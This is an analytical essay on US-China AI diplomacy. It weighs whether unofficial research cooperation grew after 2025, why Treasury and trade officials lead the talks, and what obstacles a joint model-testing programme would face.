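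The source of funding helps explain which talks last, but not why the two countries choose talks over research. Private donors probably helped the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue survive the official freeze. But publicly funded cooperation also continued in the same period. Both governments paid for the maritime meetings, and researchers with Pentagon support were still publishing with Chinese partners in 2025. Private funding hasn't led to a joint laboratory for military AI.

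### Did research cooperation intensify?

Li argues that policy cooperation on AI broke down after January 2025 while research cooperation intensified. Research needs no diplomatic agreement or government budget. US-China climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on senior political support and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term.

Much depends on what counts as research. Li includes "the joint production of technical knowledge, shared vocabulary, and risk assessments". The main examples are:

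- the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary
- the scientists' statements on red lines
- the Singapore Consensus
- studies that the Carnegie Endowment wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety
- a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University, where American and Chinese researchers compared their countries' rules for advanced AI

The glossary is shared terminology, and the red lines came from unofficial dialogue. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to technical research, but it lists questions for researchers to study and doesn't report joint results. None of these is an experiment, test or software that Americans and Chinese developed together.

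"Intensified" looks too strong, even on Li's broad definition. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams held three rounds in the year to February 2025 and only two in the next 16 months. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met three times in 2023 and 2024 and twice afterwards. Cooperation of this kind didn't clearly decline either, since the Singapore Consensus was new in 2025, so "continued" would be more accurate.

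If cooperation means only joint technical work, nobody knows whether it rose or fell. Bucknall and colleagues' figures on AI safety papers stop at 2022. The House committee's count of Pentagon-funded papers includes only the first five months of the Trump administration and isn't limited to AI. Papers also tend to appear well after the research, so a freeze in 2025 might not show up until 2026 or later. A yearly count from 2023 to 2026 of AI safety experiments with American and Chinese co-authors would be a much better test.

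Li's other claim, that official cooperation collapsed, was right about AI talks at the time. The essay said that no official framework for AI cooperation had followed the Busan meeting and that there might not be one during Trump's presidency. The two governments agreed to one in May 2026.

Li gives three reasons the unofficial network survived: AI risks are shared, no international scientific body exists to assess them, and many of the people involved know each other from institutions such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Shared risk can't be enough, because climate change is also a shared risk and cooperation on it shrank. The other two are plausible reasons for scholars to keep meeting, but they are weak evidence about whether engineers could build something together.

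### What changed from issue to issue

| Issue | Official talks or channel | Shared promise on AI | Unofficial work | Joint technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Leaders' meetings; possibly the planned nuclear-risk dialogue with Russia | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Definitions, crisis games | None known |
| Autonomous weapons | UN talks with other countries | UN principles, 2019; Bessent's account of a promise in Shenzhen | Paired definitions, draft guidelines on testing | None known on weapons; civilian papers on robot swarms |
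| AI-aided cyberattack | AI dialogue and incident channel | None | Talks on misuse by criminals and terrorists | No joint programme known |
| Biological misuse | Possibly the AI dialogue | None | Scientists' red line on AI that helps develop weapons | Shared research priorities, but no joint tests known |
| Testing of advanced models | AI dialogue; Bessent expects to trade best practices | None | Scientists' dialogues, Singapore Consensus | Civilian safety papers, but no joint government tests known |

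Washington and Beijing have made promises on the two military issues but hold no regular official talks on AI in those areas. Their new dialogue includes cyberattacks and testing, but they have made no promises on either. The two governments run no joint research programme on any of the issues.

Fear of leaking knowledge explains part of this pattern. Neither country had to give away secrets to make the nuclear promise, but a joint study of command systems would reveal a great deal.

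Fear of leaks explains the agenda less well for cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Asia Society calls AI-enabled cyber operations a particularly sensitive subject, because Americans accuse China of targeting their infrastructure and copying their AI models. It thinks technical experts may find it easier to discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, since neither country wants others to gain such weapons. If fear of leaks decided the agenda, officials would probably have started with misuse of these weapons, but in public they have said much more about cyberattacks.

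One reason may be that the Treasury leads for Washington. By May 2026 it was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that new AI models could exploit, according to Lawder. But cyberattacks might well have topped the agenda whichever ministry was in charge, because there was also a scare about them. In April, Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to attack computer networks. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Beijing first dismissed Mythos as hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. It then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed.

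The explanation based on sensitive knowledge fails more clearly for civilian science, where American and Chinese researchers write many AI papers together. These papers contain far more usable methods than any diplomatic meeting. In the 1990s the two governments even let their nuclear weapons laboratories work together. So sensitive knowledge makes joint research harder to approve but doesn't always prevent it.

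Talks also transfer some knowledge. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who sees dialogue as a way to learn how China is developing AI and where it fails. She added that without talks, Americans would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials who read this would have a good reason to say less in talks.

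### Why finance officials lead

Diplomats and White House national security staff led the Geneva talks in 2024, but by September 2026 both governments had handed the subject to two economic officials, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

According to the Asia Society, Bessent has a role in the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade negotiations with China, which Trump had put him in charge of. Bessent also had a long-standing interest in AI. On May 6, a week before the Beijing summit, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he would lead an official AI dialogue, as Fudan University notes. After the summit, Bessent named the planned AI protocols, trade and investment as its three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China.

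In September, days before the New York talks, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing risks that both countries face (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). China's commerce ministry said afterwards that follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times.

He Lifeng probably leads for China because Bessent leads for the United States. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls him the most logical counterpart for Bessent, since the two already negotiate on trade. Beijing doesn't always treat AI as an economic subject. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department co-chaired talks with Britain, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The four Chinese technology and planning agencies that took part in the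 Geneva talks also took part in these.

The table below, based mainly on the Asia Society's account, shows how far authority and expertise are spread.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the AI talks | Treasury | He Lifeng and the trade negotiators |
| Test advanced models | A Commerce Department centre called CAISI; an Energy Department agency for nuclear misuse | Several institutes, including Shanghai AI Lab, but no single state body with clear authority |
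| Decide whether a model is released | Companies, which may offer the government up to 30 days' early access | The Cyberspace Administration, for generative AI services |
| Negotiate arms control | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Run military AI | The Pentagon | The PLA |

The expertise to test advanced AI models and the power to make decisions often belong to different people, a problem the Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more of this expertise than any other US government body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models, but it can't block a release.

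CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The order has security agencies work with CAISI on a secret benchmark for models' cyberattack abilities. Americans could hardly compare it with a Chinese benchmark without revealing what worries them most.

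### What this means for weapons and joint tests

Finance officials can raise military subjects, but they can't carry out any resulting agreement. Bessent announced the promise on military decisions after Shenzhen, but only the Pentagon can change its rules on who approves a strike. The Asia Society says that China's commerce and foreign ministries can't direct the PLA either. The PLA follows commercial AI through its own science commission, whose local teams look for inventions the military could adopt. This division between civilian and military authority may be one reason the September agreements kept the AI incident channel separate from the armed forces' crisis memorandum.

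The ministries involved in talks only partly explain what the two countries agree to. The Geneva talks apparently included no defence ministry, but six months later Biden and Xi made a promise about nuclear weapons. Presidents can commit their armed forces in one sentence, whoever runs the talks, but a working group on how drone ships should behave would need naval officers at every meeting.

A joint testing programme would be difficult for similar reasons. To test jointly with China whether chatbots invent facts about ships' cargoes, for example, the Treasury would need CAISI's testers. They work for the Commerce Department, which had just tightened chip controls. According to Reuters, Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the two departments over those controls, though he played them down after Shenzhen.

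He Lifeng would have to choose a Chinese partner. Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration for talks about testing, but that agency also controls political content online. The Asia Society suggests looking to members of CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI safety institutes, because some of them test models and the network itself doesn't. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the American export blacklist since 2025.

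The partners would then have to agree on access to the models being tested. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model they can't use, but officials in Washington may see this as a request for American technology. Testing a model that anyone can download would avoid that problem. But the Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, hadn't yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, so the testers might not have met before.

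The 1990s laboratory exchange supports the idea that it matters who runs the cooperation, because the scientists' own institutions ran it with official approval. Nobody has given CAISI and a Chinese institute a similar mandate. But one exchange in another field can't show that a mandate would be enough. The presidents also influence which ministry leads, and Trump could put someone else in charge.

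### Does the American lead explain anything?

Bessent has suggested that the AI talks depend on America's lead in the technology. After Shenzhen, he also called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

By most accounts the United States was ahead in both 2024, when it held talks, and 2025, when it didn't, so a lead alone doesn't produce talks. A supporter of Bessent's view could answer that the size of the lead matters. Li says that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading Western models at a fraction of the cost. That could have made Washington less confident, and Mythos could then have restored its confidence in 2026.

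This version fits the dates, but so does the change of president. The Mythos scare also fits the return of talks in 2026. It could have made the Americans feel strong enough to talk and the Chinese feel exposed enough to want talks. Three periods are too few to separate these explanations, especially since nobody has recorded how large each government thought the gap was before it decided whether to talk.

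The effect of chip controls is just as hard to judge. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some experts think tighter controls could endanger AI talks by antagonising China. The restrictions of November 16 didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting, but Beijing had only three days to react, and snubbing Trump at a summit China was hosting would have been awkward.

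Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but another meeting between the same two leaders won't show which explanation is right. If a Chinese model clearly overtook the American ones while Trump was still president, and Washington kept talking, Bessent's explanation would look wrong. If the talks stopped again under a new American president while the gap stayed about the same, that would be fairly strong evidence that they depend on the president more than on the lead.
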